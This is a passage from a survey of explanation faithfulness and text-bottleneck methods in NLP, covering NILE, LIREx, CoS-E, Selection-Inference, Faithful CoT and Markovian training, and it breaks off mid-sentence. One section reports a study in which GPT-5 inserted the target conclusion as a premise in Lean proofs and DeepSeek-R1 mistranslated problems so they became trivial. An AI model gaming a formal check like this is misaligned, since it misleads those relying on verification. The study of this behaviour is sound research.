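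Kumar and Talukdar also cite the contradictory explanations that Camburu and colleagues reported in *Make Up Your Mind!*. They took an explanation from the attention model and either negated it or rewrote it in the form used for another label. They trained a second network to propose a hypothesis that might lead the model to generate the altered explanation. With a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" led to "Snowboarding is done outside" and the label "entailment", while "The guy is outside" led to "Snowboarding is not done outside" and "contradiction". Camburu and colleagues found 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test examples and estimated that about 443 came from realistic hypotheses.

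A writer that picked a label and then invented a fact to support it would make errors like this. So would a writer that was unreliable about snowboarding, and Camburu and colleagues say that their test cannot distinguish the two. Kumar and Talukdar's argument also doesn't establish whether the writer arrives at the label before the explanation. A network that works out that a woman is a person may arrive at both together, and the explanation could then be faithful. The reader would behave the same way whether the label came first or the two came together, as with the running totals in the sum.

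### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar address this by generating an explanation for each of the three labels and having the reader choose among them. They fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on the explanations for a single label. For any pair, each copy then generates an explanation supporting its own label. In one of their examples, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment model produced "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction model produced "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." Because every pair comes with all three sentence forms, the reader can't get the answer by recognizing a form and has to judge which explanation is believable.

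They tried three ways of scoring the explanations. The simplest scores each explanation separately and picks the highest. The second also counts evidence against a label, so a false entailment explanation like "A dog is a cat" raises the score for contradiction. The third joins the three explanations into a single text and gives it to RoBERTa, a pretrained model, without a fixed rule for weighting them.

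Kumar and Talukdar built versions of NILE with and without the sentence pair as input to the model that reads the explanations. They also rebuilt Camburu's explain-then-predict with the newer models, and tested every system without further training on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied genres. The table shows the best scoring method for each version of NILE.

| System | What the final classifier sees | SNLI | MultiNLI |
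|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The pair | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt | One explanation | 86.22% | 56.11% |
| NILE, text only | Three explanations | 88.11% | 61.33% |
| NILE, with the pair | The pair and three explanations | 90.91% | 72.94% |

Restricting the predictor to the explanation text reduced accuracy more here than in 2018. Newer models improved the ordinary classifier by more than seven points and explain-then-predict by less than five, so the gap between them grew from 2.3 points to 5.3. On MultiNLI the gap was 23 points, presumably because an unfamiliar kind of sentence is harder to explain than to classify. Using three explanations recovered some of the loss, but the text-only version stayed well below the ordinary classifier on both datasets. NILE came close to the ordinary classifier on SNLI only when its predictor could also see the sentence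 pair, and so no longer relied on the explanation text alone.

With the pair available, the reader might ignore what the explanations mean. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one of the same form from another pair, such as one entailment explanation with another. Accuracy fell only from about 92% to between 88 and 90%. The reader apparently used the form to tell which label it was scoring, then judged the pair directly. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, likewise found models partly robust to randomly swapped explanations in a prompt's worked examples.

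Kumar and Talukdar then added mismatched explanations of the right form to the training data and taught the reader to score them below the real one. After this training, the swap reduced accuracy from about 91% to between 32 and 35%, which is chance for three labels. The reader's predictions now depended on having a matching explanation, but it had trained on almost exactly this test. It could also classify the pair directly and use the explanation only to check that the topics match. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix leaves room for other shortcuts.

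Their experiments also exposed a problem with sufficiency, a common measure of faithfulness used for word extracts. Given only the explanations, without the sentence pair, the first reader still scored 69 to 75%, while the retrained one scored 41 to 46%. By this measure the first reader looks more faithful, although its answers depended little on what the explanations meant.

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, object that a generator tied to one label will produce support for it regardless of the facts. Their example is "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument", an explanation for the wrong label. NILE generates such sentences intentionally and relies on a classifier to reject them, so they do harm whenever it fails to. Instead of a label, the generator in LIREx receives the hypothesis with the important words in brackets, and another network chooses those words separately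 for each label. An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from the pair, and the system keeps the explanation for that label. The final classifier receives that explanation along with the pair and reaches 91.87% on SNLI, 0.32 points above the baseline. LIREx therefore predicts a label before it chooses an explanation, which is the order that Kumar and Talukdar suspected in explain-then-predict.

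Automated provers can take the place of a trained reader. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) uses a language model to translate an explanation into axioms, and then provers try to derive the hypothesis from the premise and those axioms. A prover doesn't use familiar phrasing as a clue to the answer, as a trained reader might. However, it doesn't check whether the axioms are true, so a false one such as "every propeller is a ball" could still complete a valid proof.

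### The case for predicting first

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, argue for abandoning the explain-first order for two reasons. First, explanations cost more to collect than labels, and a system that predicts first can train its classifier on every labeled pair, with or without an explanation. Second, the predictor in an explain-first system is usually trained on human explanations but then has to work with generated ones, which are worse.

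They compared the two orders using T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, and varied how many of the human explanations they used for training. The second stage of their explain-first system receives the sentence pair as well as the explanation, so the system is not a text bottleneck.

| Share of explanations used | Predict first | Explain first | Explain first, second stage trained on generated explanations |
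|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.81% | 83.87% | 90.16% |
| 30% | 90.81% | 87.12% | 90.21% |
| 100% | 90.81% | 89.22% | 90.34% |

When all the explanations were used, training the second stage on generated text removed most of the difference. Camburu's second-stage model had the same mismatch between training and test text, so some of the two points of accuracy that explain-then-predict lost in 2018 may have come from the training data rather than from hiding the sentence pair.

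Jang and Lukasiewicz also trained readers that were given only explanations, a test that Wiegreffe and colleagues had introduced in their comparison of T5 models. Such a reader scored 97.90% on human explanations but 88.27% on explanations from the explain-first writer, even though it had trained on that writer's output. The second test is the closest they come to a real text bottleneck, and its score is about two and a half points below that of the classifier that received the sentence pair.

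The same test on the predict-first system gave 89.94%. In that system, the writer received the classifier's prediction and wrote an explanation for it, so the explanation played no part in the decision. A reader that never saw the pair still came close to the classifier's 90.81% accuracy using those explanations, and did better than it had with explanations written before the prediction.

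## Commonsense questions, where the explanation alone is not enough

Hiding the sentence pair hurts performance only slightly on e-SNLI, partly because Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense without it. But people usually explain things to someone who has heard the question, so they leave out whatever was already in it. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested how a text bottleneck performs when the model that generates its text is trained on explanations like these.

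The explanations come from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset that Rajani, McCann and colleagues introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). It adds explanations to an existing set of multiple-choice questions. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This supplies the common knowledge needed to answer the question, but a reader who sees only the explanation has to guess what was asked. "Have fun" is the closest match to "a good time", but the explanation doesn't rule out a question about how people describe a hamburger, and the answer to that would be "tasty".

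Rajani and colleagues showed crowd workers a question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. Workers highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote an explanation of at least four words. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the instructions had far fewer constraints than those for e-SNLI and did not require self-contained text. Version 1.0 of the dataset has 7,610 training questions with three options each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five.

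### What each model receives

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters.

| Model | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Question and options | Explanation |
| Text-only reader | Explanation and options | Answer |
| Reader with the question | Question, options and explanation | Answer |
| Direct model | Question and options | Answer |
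| Joint model | Question and options | Answer, then explanation |

The pipeline consists of a writer and a text-only reader, trained separately. Its text bottleneck is slightly loose because, for CoS-E, the reader also receives the answer options, which narrow down what the question could have been. The joint model predicts and explains in a single output.

### One reader, three sources of text

In the first experiment, the text-only reader trained on human explanations and then predicted answers from three kinds of text. The last column gives the direct model's accuracy for comparison.

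| Dataset | Human text | Joint model's text | Pipeline writer's text | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% | 69.16% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% | 61.75% |
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% | 90.95% |

The pipeline scored about 16 points below the direct model on both versions of CoS-E, but less than two points below it on e-SNLI.

On CoS-E, the reader scored about eight points higher with the joint model's explanations than with the pipeline's. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a writer needs to train on the answers as well as the explanations. But the gap may arise because the joint model produces its answer first and can then repeat it in the explanation. For the hamburger question, it answered "have fun" and added "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A reader can copy the answer from that sentence, even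 though it explains nothing. The reader's accuracy of 62.00% is also close to the joint model's own 64.84%, as we would expect if most of the joint model's explanations named its answer.

Human explanations are a generous standard too, because the people who wrote them had the correct answer in front of them. The writer has to work it out. Suppose it knew the answer as often as the direct model does and expressed it as clearly as people do. On version 1.0, the pipeline would then score about

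$$0.69 \times 0.85 + 0.31 \times 0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.61.$$

The first term covers cases where the writer supports the right option and the reader recognizes it. The second covers cases where the writer supports a wrong option but the reader misreads the text and picks the right one by chance. The same calculation gives 45% for version 1.11 and 89% for e-SNLI, almost exactly the real scores. The pipeline did clearly worse than predicted only on version 1.0, by about eight points. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of the generated text was poor because it supported the wrong answer, not because it was unclear.

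### Giving the question back

The second experiment used only human explanations and compared a predictor that saw just the explanation with one that also saw the question. Adding the question raised accuracy by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0, to 90.42%, and by 12.21 points on v1.11, to 80.84%. On e-SNLI the gain was 1.05 points. Rajani and colleagues had found nearly the same gap on v1.0 with BERT, which scored 84.5% without the question and 89.8% with it. When they gave BERT only the words that people had highlighted in the question, it scored 53.0%, so a selector like those of 2016 would do badly here even if it picked the same words as a person.

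The two experiments isolate different losses, and poor text caused the larger one on both versions. On version 1.0, the reader lost 31 points when the writer's text replaced human text, and less than six because human text leaves some information to the question. On version 1.11, the losses were 23 and 12 points.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested a reader that saw the question along with the pipeline's text. It scored roughly 57% on version 1.0 and 49% on version 1.11, about 12 and 13 points below the direct model and only three or four points above the text-only reader. The reader given the question had trained on explanations by people who knew the answer, so it had learned to rely on the text even where the question alone would have led to a better answer.

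Training the reader on generated text removed most of the loss in Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiments on e-SNLI. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, used the same approach on CoS-E v1.11 with a reader that also saw the question. When every training question came with generated text, this reader scored 44%, compared with 57% for a model given the question alone. One possible reason is that the writer had trained on those same questions, so its text for them was probably better than its text for new ones.

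### How much did the human explanations contain?

The 12-point gain on version 1.11 is a poor measure of what a good explanation leaves out, because many of the human explanations are not good. In Sun and colleagues' study, one author sorted all 1,221 validation explanations by hand.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
| Adds none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

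For example, the explanation of why someone would like a large house was "This word is most relevant". Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 questions, probably by a single annotator. Part of the 12 points therefore reflects careless annotation. Version 1.0 does not have this problem, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues, and its explanations are nearly twice as long. Its gain of 5.58 points is the better estimate of how much the question adds to an ordinary explanation.

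Even the version 1.0 explanations often help by naming the answer, which appears in 58% of them. Hase and colleagues treat a text-only reader's success as a sign of answer leakage and estimate that about 85% of human CoS-E explanations leak. Wiegreffe and colleagues report a reader accuracy of almost the same percentage, which they consider too low. Both interpretations fit the result, because a reader that gets the answer from the text may have followed an argument or copied a phrase. Rajani and colleagues used only the explanations that shared no word with any option, about 23% of the total. With these explanations and the question, BERT scored 67.6%, compared with 63.8% for a model without explanations and 89.8% with the full set.

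People did much worse than the trained readers. Given a human explanation from version 1.0 without its question, Rajani's annotators chose the correct answer about 52% of the time. Sun and colleagues' annotators were correct 43% of the time on version 1.11. They could answer "cannot tell", whereas a model always has to guess, which explains some of the gap. The trained readers may also have learned which options tend to be correct, or which phrases tend to accompany the correct one, and that would make the explanations look more complete than they are.

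### Why e-SNLI loses less

Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gain from adding the question on e-SNLI to the instruction to write self-contained explanations. They suggest that the size of the training set also helps explain why the pipeline's text was almost as useful as the joint model's on this dataset. E-SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs and three labels, and is 72 times larger than CoS-E v1.0. The model that writes the explanations can see roughly 180,000 examples for each label and learn the usual sentence forms. CoS-E v1.0 has 6,387 different answer options, so it has no recurring labels that a model could associate with such forms.

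The raw gain also makes the sentence pair look less useful than it was, because the text-only reader already made few mistakes on human e-SNLI explanations. Adding the pair cut its error rate from 2.3% to 1.3%, a reduction of about 45%. Adding the question cut the error rate by 37% on CoS-E v1.0 and 39% on v1.11.

### The joint model as an alternative

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines are a poor choice for tasks like these and turn to the joint model. On CoS-E v1.0, it was 11 points more accurate than the pipeline with half as many parameters, but four points less accurate than the direct model. The joint model generates its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't be a step towards that answer. They therefore tested the weaker condition that the answer and explanation depend on the same parts of the input.

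In one test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. On version 1.0, the answers and explanations both held up at low noise levels and broke down at about the same point. In the other test, they removed the words that most influenced the answer and retrained the model. This hurt the explanations more than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered to the explanation likewise hurt the answers. They present these results as a necessary check but not proof of faithfulness. A model that picked its answer by a shortcut and then wrote a sentence about the same words could pass both tests.

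### A writer trained to leave nothing out

The case against pipelines rests on small models that imitated short human explanations. Training did not reward the explanation writer for including what the answer predictor would need. The writer could have produced "People who eat a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun, because meals with friends are usually a good time", and the predictor would have missed nothing important by not seeing the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that deliberately collecting such self-contained explanations doesn't make the task less unnatural. This objection is reasonable when people are asked to write the explanations, but weaker when both the writer and the predictor are models.

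People can write fuller explanations when the instructions ask for them. ECQA, a later dataset, covers the same questions as CoS-E v1.11 and explains why the right option is right and the others are wrong. Sun and colleagues' annotators picked the correct answer from ECQA explanations alone 78% of the time, compared with 43% for CoS-E. But every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option, which creates a new shortcut. A T5 model given the question and trained on 5% of the explanations scored 94% with the sentences in their original order and 77% when Sun and colleagues shuffled them.

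Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a writer directly on the reader's success, with no human explanations. Their writer receives the question without the options and produces a few words. The simplest version of their reader never sees the question. It compares the writer's words $c$ with each option $a_i$ and scores the option by

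$$s_i = \frac{1}{|c|\,|a_i|} \sum_{j} \sum_{k} e_{c_j} \cdot e_{a_{i,k}},$$

where each $e$ is a list of numbers representing one word. This is the average similarity between the words in the text and the words in the option. To get a gradient through the choice of words, they pass real words to the reader but calculate the gradient as if the writer had passed on a blend of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities.

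With five options per question, the best text-only system scored 58.0%. A model that gave the same simple reader a list of numbers instead of words scored 63.7%, so switching to words lowered the score by about six points. An ordinary model that processed the question and options together scored 71.0%. With three words of text, training the writer on the reader's success gave 54.0%, somewhat better than the 50.8% from training it to reproduce the correct answer.

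The resulting text was more often enough to answer the question, but it was not an explanation. For a question about where someone might store an unused chess set, one version of the writer produced "cupboard closet garage drawer cabinet". The correct option was "cupboard". The training signal from the reader rewarded words that resembled the correct option, so the writer learned to list likely answers. When Latcinnik and Berant tried using a single reader, a full language model that could see the question, the writer's words became meaningless, and removing them did not change the accuracy.

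A reader this simple can't follow an argument, so training gave the writer no incentive to make one. Later work trained larger models to write full sentences for a reader that doesn't see the question, with mixed results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Viteri and colleagues matched a version that kept the question (79.9% against 78.6%), but they fell 13 points short of it on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

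## Selection-Inference: a restricted reader at every reasoning step

In an explain-then-predict pipeline, the writer finishes its argument before the reader receives any of it, so the reader can copy an answer stated at the end. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) instead restricts the reader at every reasoning step by splitting each step between two modules. The selection module sees the question and picks a few statements from a list. The inference module sees only those statements and writes down what follows from them.

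The list, or context, comes with the question and contains everything needed to answer it, usually among some irrelevant statements. Let $q$ be the question and $C_t$ the context at step $t$. Each step computes a selection $s_t$ and an inference $i_t$, and then adds the inference to the context:

$$s_t = \text{Select}(q, C_t), \qquad i_t = \text{Infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{i_t\}.$$

Each step is a small text bottleneck, and the last inference gives the answer. The selection module resembles the word selectors of 2016, but it can also pick intermediate results. In the sum 17 + 25 + 8 + 40 + 36, it could first pick 17 and 25, then pick 8 and the 42 that the inference module added to the list.

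Creswell and colleagues used a frozen 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family for both modules, with five worked examples in each prompt. When the selection module generated text freely, the output often included made-up facts. So they had the model score every statement already in the context and took the most probable one, repeating this until the selection was complete.

### A two-step deduction

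ProofWriter is a collection of artificial puzzles made of short facts and rules. In one example from the paper, the context has eight rules and two facts: the lion sees the dog, and the dog sees the lion. The system must decide whether "The dog eats the dog" is true. The trace below comes from a later version with fine-tuned modules.

| Step | Module | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
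| 1 | Selection | The question, eight rules and two facts | The rule that the dog is nice if it and the lion see each other, plus both facts |
| 1 | Inference | That rule and those two facts | "The dog is nice" |
| 2 | Selection | The question and the context, which now includes "The dog is nice" | The rule "If someone is nice then they eat the dog", plus the new fact |
| 2 | Inference | That rule and that fact | "The dog eats the dog" |

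The inference module's input did not include the statement in question, so the module could derive "The dog eats the dog" only from the rule and the fact it was given. A person can check either inference by reading two or three sentences.

Another trace contains an error that such a check would catch. In the context, Erin is green, rough and blue, and the system must decide whether she is "not quiet". The selection module picked the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white", along with the facts that Erin is green and rough. The inference module concluded that Erin is white, although nothing says she is smart. The next step used that conclusion to reach the right answer. A different rule, that rough things are white, would have justified the conclusion. The inference module had trained only on correct selections, in which the facts always meet the rule's conditions, so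 it may have learned to state a rule's conclusion without checking whether its conditions are met.

### How much the steps improved accuracy

Creswell and colleagues tested the prompted version on ten tasks. Five were ProofWriter sets that need zero to five deduction steps, and five came from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial reading puzzles. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
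|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, written out | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought, written out | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference, written out | 58.75% | not tested |
| Direct answer, chosen from options | 57.31% | 51.45% |

The small model with Selection-Inference beat a model 40 times its size, but the comparison with direct answering is misleading because written answers had to match the correct one exactly. The small model's score for direct answering rose from about 3% to 57% when it could choose from the options, so most of its failures probably came from giving answers in the wrong form. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is fairer because those prompts contained the same worked reasoning.

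The average is also weak evidence about long chains of reasoning, because the system ran for only one step on most of the ten tasks, and its lead on ProofWriter shrank as the puzzles got deeper. The scoring on ProofWriter helped too, because the system answered "true" if it derived the statement and "false" otherwise. A system that derived nothing would still be right about half the time, and the prompted version scored 57.93%.

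Fine-tuning both modules on single steps raised that to 78.95%. The inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates. After 40,000 updates, the selection module still had trouble with the early steps of deep puzzles, which require planning ahead. The other methods in this comparison were not fine-tuned, so the gain shows that training the modules helps, but not that separating them does.

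### Knowing when to stop

The original system ran for a fixed number of steps, which for ProofWriter matched the known depth of the puzzle. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) stopped relying on a preset number of steps and added a search over possible traces. They fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each component and never trained the components on whether the final answer was right.

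The selection module outputs only sentence labels, such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1". Ordinary code then replaces each label with its sentence, so the module can't invent a fact or reword one.

A third model, the halter, decides when to stop. After each step it receives the question and the latest inference and predicts whether the question can now be answered. If so, it receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option closest to the inference. If the system reaches its step limit first, it answers "Unknown". On ProofWriter, the halter does both jobs at once, so it sees the question when it answers. This weakens the restriction less than it might seem, because the question there is a statement to test, and the dataset also contains the negation of every such statement.

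The fourth component, the value function, estimates whether the latest step in a partial trace is correct. To train it, Creswell and Shanahan made incorrect steps by replacing one supporting statement in a correct step with a random one. The system uses the value function's scores in a beam search, generating several possible next steps and extending only the traces that score best.

They tested the system on ProofWriter and on EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions that come with relevant facts. One version of the science task supplies only the facts needed, and a harder version adds distractors. In the table, "whole proof" means that a single model was given the question and wrote every step in one pass.

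| System | ProofWriter, all depths | ProofWriter, depth 5 | Science, needed facts only | Science, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof and answer from one model | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Whole proof, then halter | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Whole proof, halter and search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-Inference and halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
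| Selection-Inference, halter and search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

The halter made a large difference whether or not the steps were restricted. Hiding the question at every step lowered scores by one to seven points without search and had roughly no effect with search. Some of the loss on the science questions comes from the halter, which picked the right option only 88.8% of the time even when it had a correct proof.

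The systems' traces differed more than their accuracy. On the science questions with distractors, the whole-proof system with search made up facts in 40% of problems, while Selection-Inference made up none. On ProofWriter, hardly any of the systems made up facts.

### Whether the answers depended on the trace

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the systems used the context at all by replacing the facts for each science question with facts from another question. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4% for Selection-Inference with the halter, and from 64.6% to 30.0% for the model that wrote both proof and answer. They interpret the 30.0% as evidence that this model could answer without using the context. I think the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because guessing among four options would give about 25%. Selection-Inference scored lower partly because it could answer "Unknown", which counted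 as wrong.

In the more revealing ProofWriter version of the test, the context contained the rules needed for each proof but none of the facts, so no valid proof was possible. The model that wrote both proof and answer still scored 61.2%, only four points below its normal score. The stepwise system handled the missing facts much better. It declined to answer 69.7% of the problems, and its score dropped from 78.3% to 29.5%.

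But those two figures also imply that, without the facts, it still answered about 30% of the problems and got nearly all of those right. The Erin trace suggests that the selection module could pick the last rule of the proof, and the inference module could assert that rule's conclusion even though nothing met the rule's conditions. That conclusion would usually answer the question correctly, because the context held only the rules that the correct proof used. Hiding the question from the inference module doesn't prevent this, because the selection module has seen the question and can choose a rule that answers it.

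### What a check of each step covers

When only the final answer predictor is restricted, a correct answer is weak evidence that the earlier steps are valid. Creswell and Shanahan found that EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model that they adapted to answer questions, often ended a ProofWriter proof with a conclusion that helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the statements it cited. An inference module that sees only those statements can't work backwards from the question. A person or another program can also test each inference separately, and a wrong one can be corrected before the later steps run again.

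A valid chain of inferences doesn't show why the system chose the statements it reasoned from. In one bAbI puzzle, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what color Julius the rhino is. The selection module picked Greg, and the inference module concluded that Julius is green. The trace shows which rhino the answer came from, which Creswell and colleagues reasonably count as an advantage. But it doesn't show why the selection module passed over the two white rhinos, and that choice determined the answer. The value function adds to the problem because it also sees the question and determines which traces are kept.

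The other limitation is that the context must already contain the necessary facts. The inference module can combine statements, but the method has no step for looking up missing facts. For the commonsense question about eating a hamburger with friends, someone would first have to add that people enjoy meals with friends, and supplying that fact is most of the work of answering the question. Both papers leave retrieving such facts to future work.

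Selection also gets harder as the context grows. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Selection-Inference on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model in *LAMBADA* and found that later inferences succeeded less often than earlier ones. Among five-step ProofWriter puzzles where a proof existed but the system failed to find it, all five inferences were different in only 29%, and the system produced the same inference five times in 7%.

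LAMBADA works backwards, from the statement to be proved to the facts that would support it. On the deepest ProofWriter puzzles, its accuracy was 56% higher than Selection-Inference's in relative terms, and it needed about a twelfth as many model calls. It is more efficient partly because it drops the restriction, so the module that checks a fact also sees the goal the fact is supposed to prove. Kazemi and colleagues checked a sample of its proofs by hand and still found most of them correct. With chain-of-thought prompting, only 28% of the sampled proofs behind right answers were correct.

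### A program as the reader

A language model that reads a selection can still get the inference wrong, as it did with Erin. Replacing the model with a program removes that source of error. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the question into code, with comments that break the problem into smaller questions. A solver then runs the code to get the answer. Depending on the task, the solver is a Python interpreter, a logic program, a planner or a small set of rules about family relationships.

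In one problem, Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long as Rob to shingle a house, and Rob takes two hours. The translation sets `minutes_rob = 2 * 60` and then `minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40`, and Python returns 280. The same language model with chain-of-thought prompting answered 120.

With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, the method beat chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. It scored 72.3% against 63.3% on grade-school mathematics, 81.6% against 59.9% on questions about dates, and 58.9% against 48.5% on family relationships. It did worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, scoring 63.0% against 72.5%. Syntax errors in the code caused 29% of the method's failures on questions that only chain-of-thought prompting got right.

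Lyu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness need not reduce accuracy. However, their solver also does arithmetic that Codex did badly. When they had Codex work out the answer from its own code, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 50.8 points. The gain therefore comes largely from the solver's arithmetic, and we can't infer from it how much accuracy would be lost by hiding the question from a reader that is itself a language model.

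The solver's part in the answer is completely explained, because anyone can run the same code and get the same result. The translation is still unexplained, and Lyu and colleagues describe it as "still opaque". For the sum from earlier, a translator could work out the total itself and write `answer = 126`, and the solver would return 126 just as it would after a real addition. The comments don't prevent this, because the solver ignores them.

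Unlike Selection-Inference, the translator can also add facts from memory, such as the density of an apple in a question about whether apples sink. This removes the need for a complete context, but the added facts may be wrong. One program reached the right answer about Karachi and Alexander the Great after stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the reasoning behind correct answers. The workers judged more than 90% of it fully correct on the mathematics problems but only 66.7% on StrategyQA, although they wrongly rejected some sound reasoning.

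### Translation errors in later systems

Later work kept the solver and had the same problem with translation. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for several kinds of solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested what happens when the translation is wrong. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove the conclusion in a separate stage without changing the translation. This was not a text bottleneck, because the proving stage could still see the original problem.

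GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed attempt at a proof. In more than half of the runs with added premises that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the added premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in a way that made the proof easy. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was about the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, which left nothing to prove. Comparing the two stages reveals an added premise, but Lean cannot detect this kind of mistranslation. Such distortions were rare when a single stage did both the translation and the proof.

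A solver can also be too strict when a translation is incomplete. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) translated clauses from real contracts into logic, then compared how accurately the solver Z3 and the language model that wrote the formulas could read them. All five language models tested were more accurate than Z3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% against Z3's 74.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.2% against 45.3%. The formulas often lacked an assumption that the verdict needed. Z3 then found that nothing followed, while the language model filled the gap and presented its verdict as if it had worked through the logic. A reader with background knowledge can make up for a poor translation, but its answer then depends on more than the text.

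The original reason for splitting deductions into small steps has also weakened. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) classes both DeepMind systems as ways to improve answers with extra computation, and current models need less of that help. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on deductions up to 16 steps deep, and most other models declined sharply only after ten. Checking each step is still useful at those lengths, and it doesn't require hiding the question. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), one model sees the whole problem and writes every step. Each step must list fewer than five supporting statements, name one rule and state one new formula, so that a program can verify it separately.

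## Markovian training: reinforcement learning with the question removed

The models that generated explanations for e-SNLI and CoS-E were trained to imitate human-written ones, and Selection-Inference needed a supplied list of facts. Viteri et al. (ICLR 2026) use neither human-written explanations nor supplied facts. They start with an ordinary language model and a set of questions with known answers, then use reinforcement learning to favor generated text that makes the correct answer probable after the question is removed.

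The method is called Markovian because the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. In the general version, a model reads a stream of observations and, after each one, rewrites a short text that serves as its state. It must predict the next observation from that state alone. The shortest case is a question followed by its answer, and almost all the experiments use it.

### One model in both roles

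The writer and the reader are the same network, in most experiments Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $u_\theta$ for its behavior as writer and $\pi_\theta$ for its behavior as reader, the factorisation is the one that defines a text bottleneck:

$$p_\theta(r, a \mid q) = u_\theta(r \mid q)\; \pi_\theta(a \mid r).$$

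The same $\theta$ appears in both factors, so training changes the reader along with the writer. Only a baseline stays frozen. This is a copy of the original model, which writes its own text $r'$ about the question and then scores the correct answer from it. The reward is the difference between the two scores,

$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid r) - \ln \pi'(a \mid r'),$$

where $\pi'$ is the frozen copy acting as reader. A positive reward means that the trained model, using its own text, found the correct answer more probable than the original model did using its own.

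In an earlier version of the paper, Viteri and colleagues froze the reader too, so its predictions did not fully reflect what the writer had learned. They trained Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, on sums of fifteen numbers. Up to 90% of its texts eventually stated the correct total, but the frozen reader gave each correct digit a probability of only about 50%. After the word "Answer:", it spread its probability over words as well as digits. A reader that is also trained can learn the format.

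### The training loop

The final version uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. One round goes as follows.

1. Take a question $q$ and its correct answer $a$ from the training data.
2. Have the frozen model write a baseline text $r'$.
3. Have the model in training write several texts $r_1, \dots, r_n$ about the same question.
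4. Remove the question, and compute the log-probability of $a$ after each text.
5. Subtract the baseline's log-probability to get the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$.
6. Subtract the average reward from each one and divide by their standard deviation. The results $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the advantages.
7. Adjust the weights to reduce a loss with three parts.

In outline, the loss is

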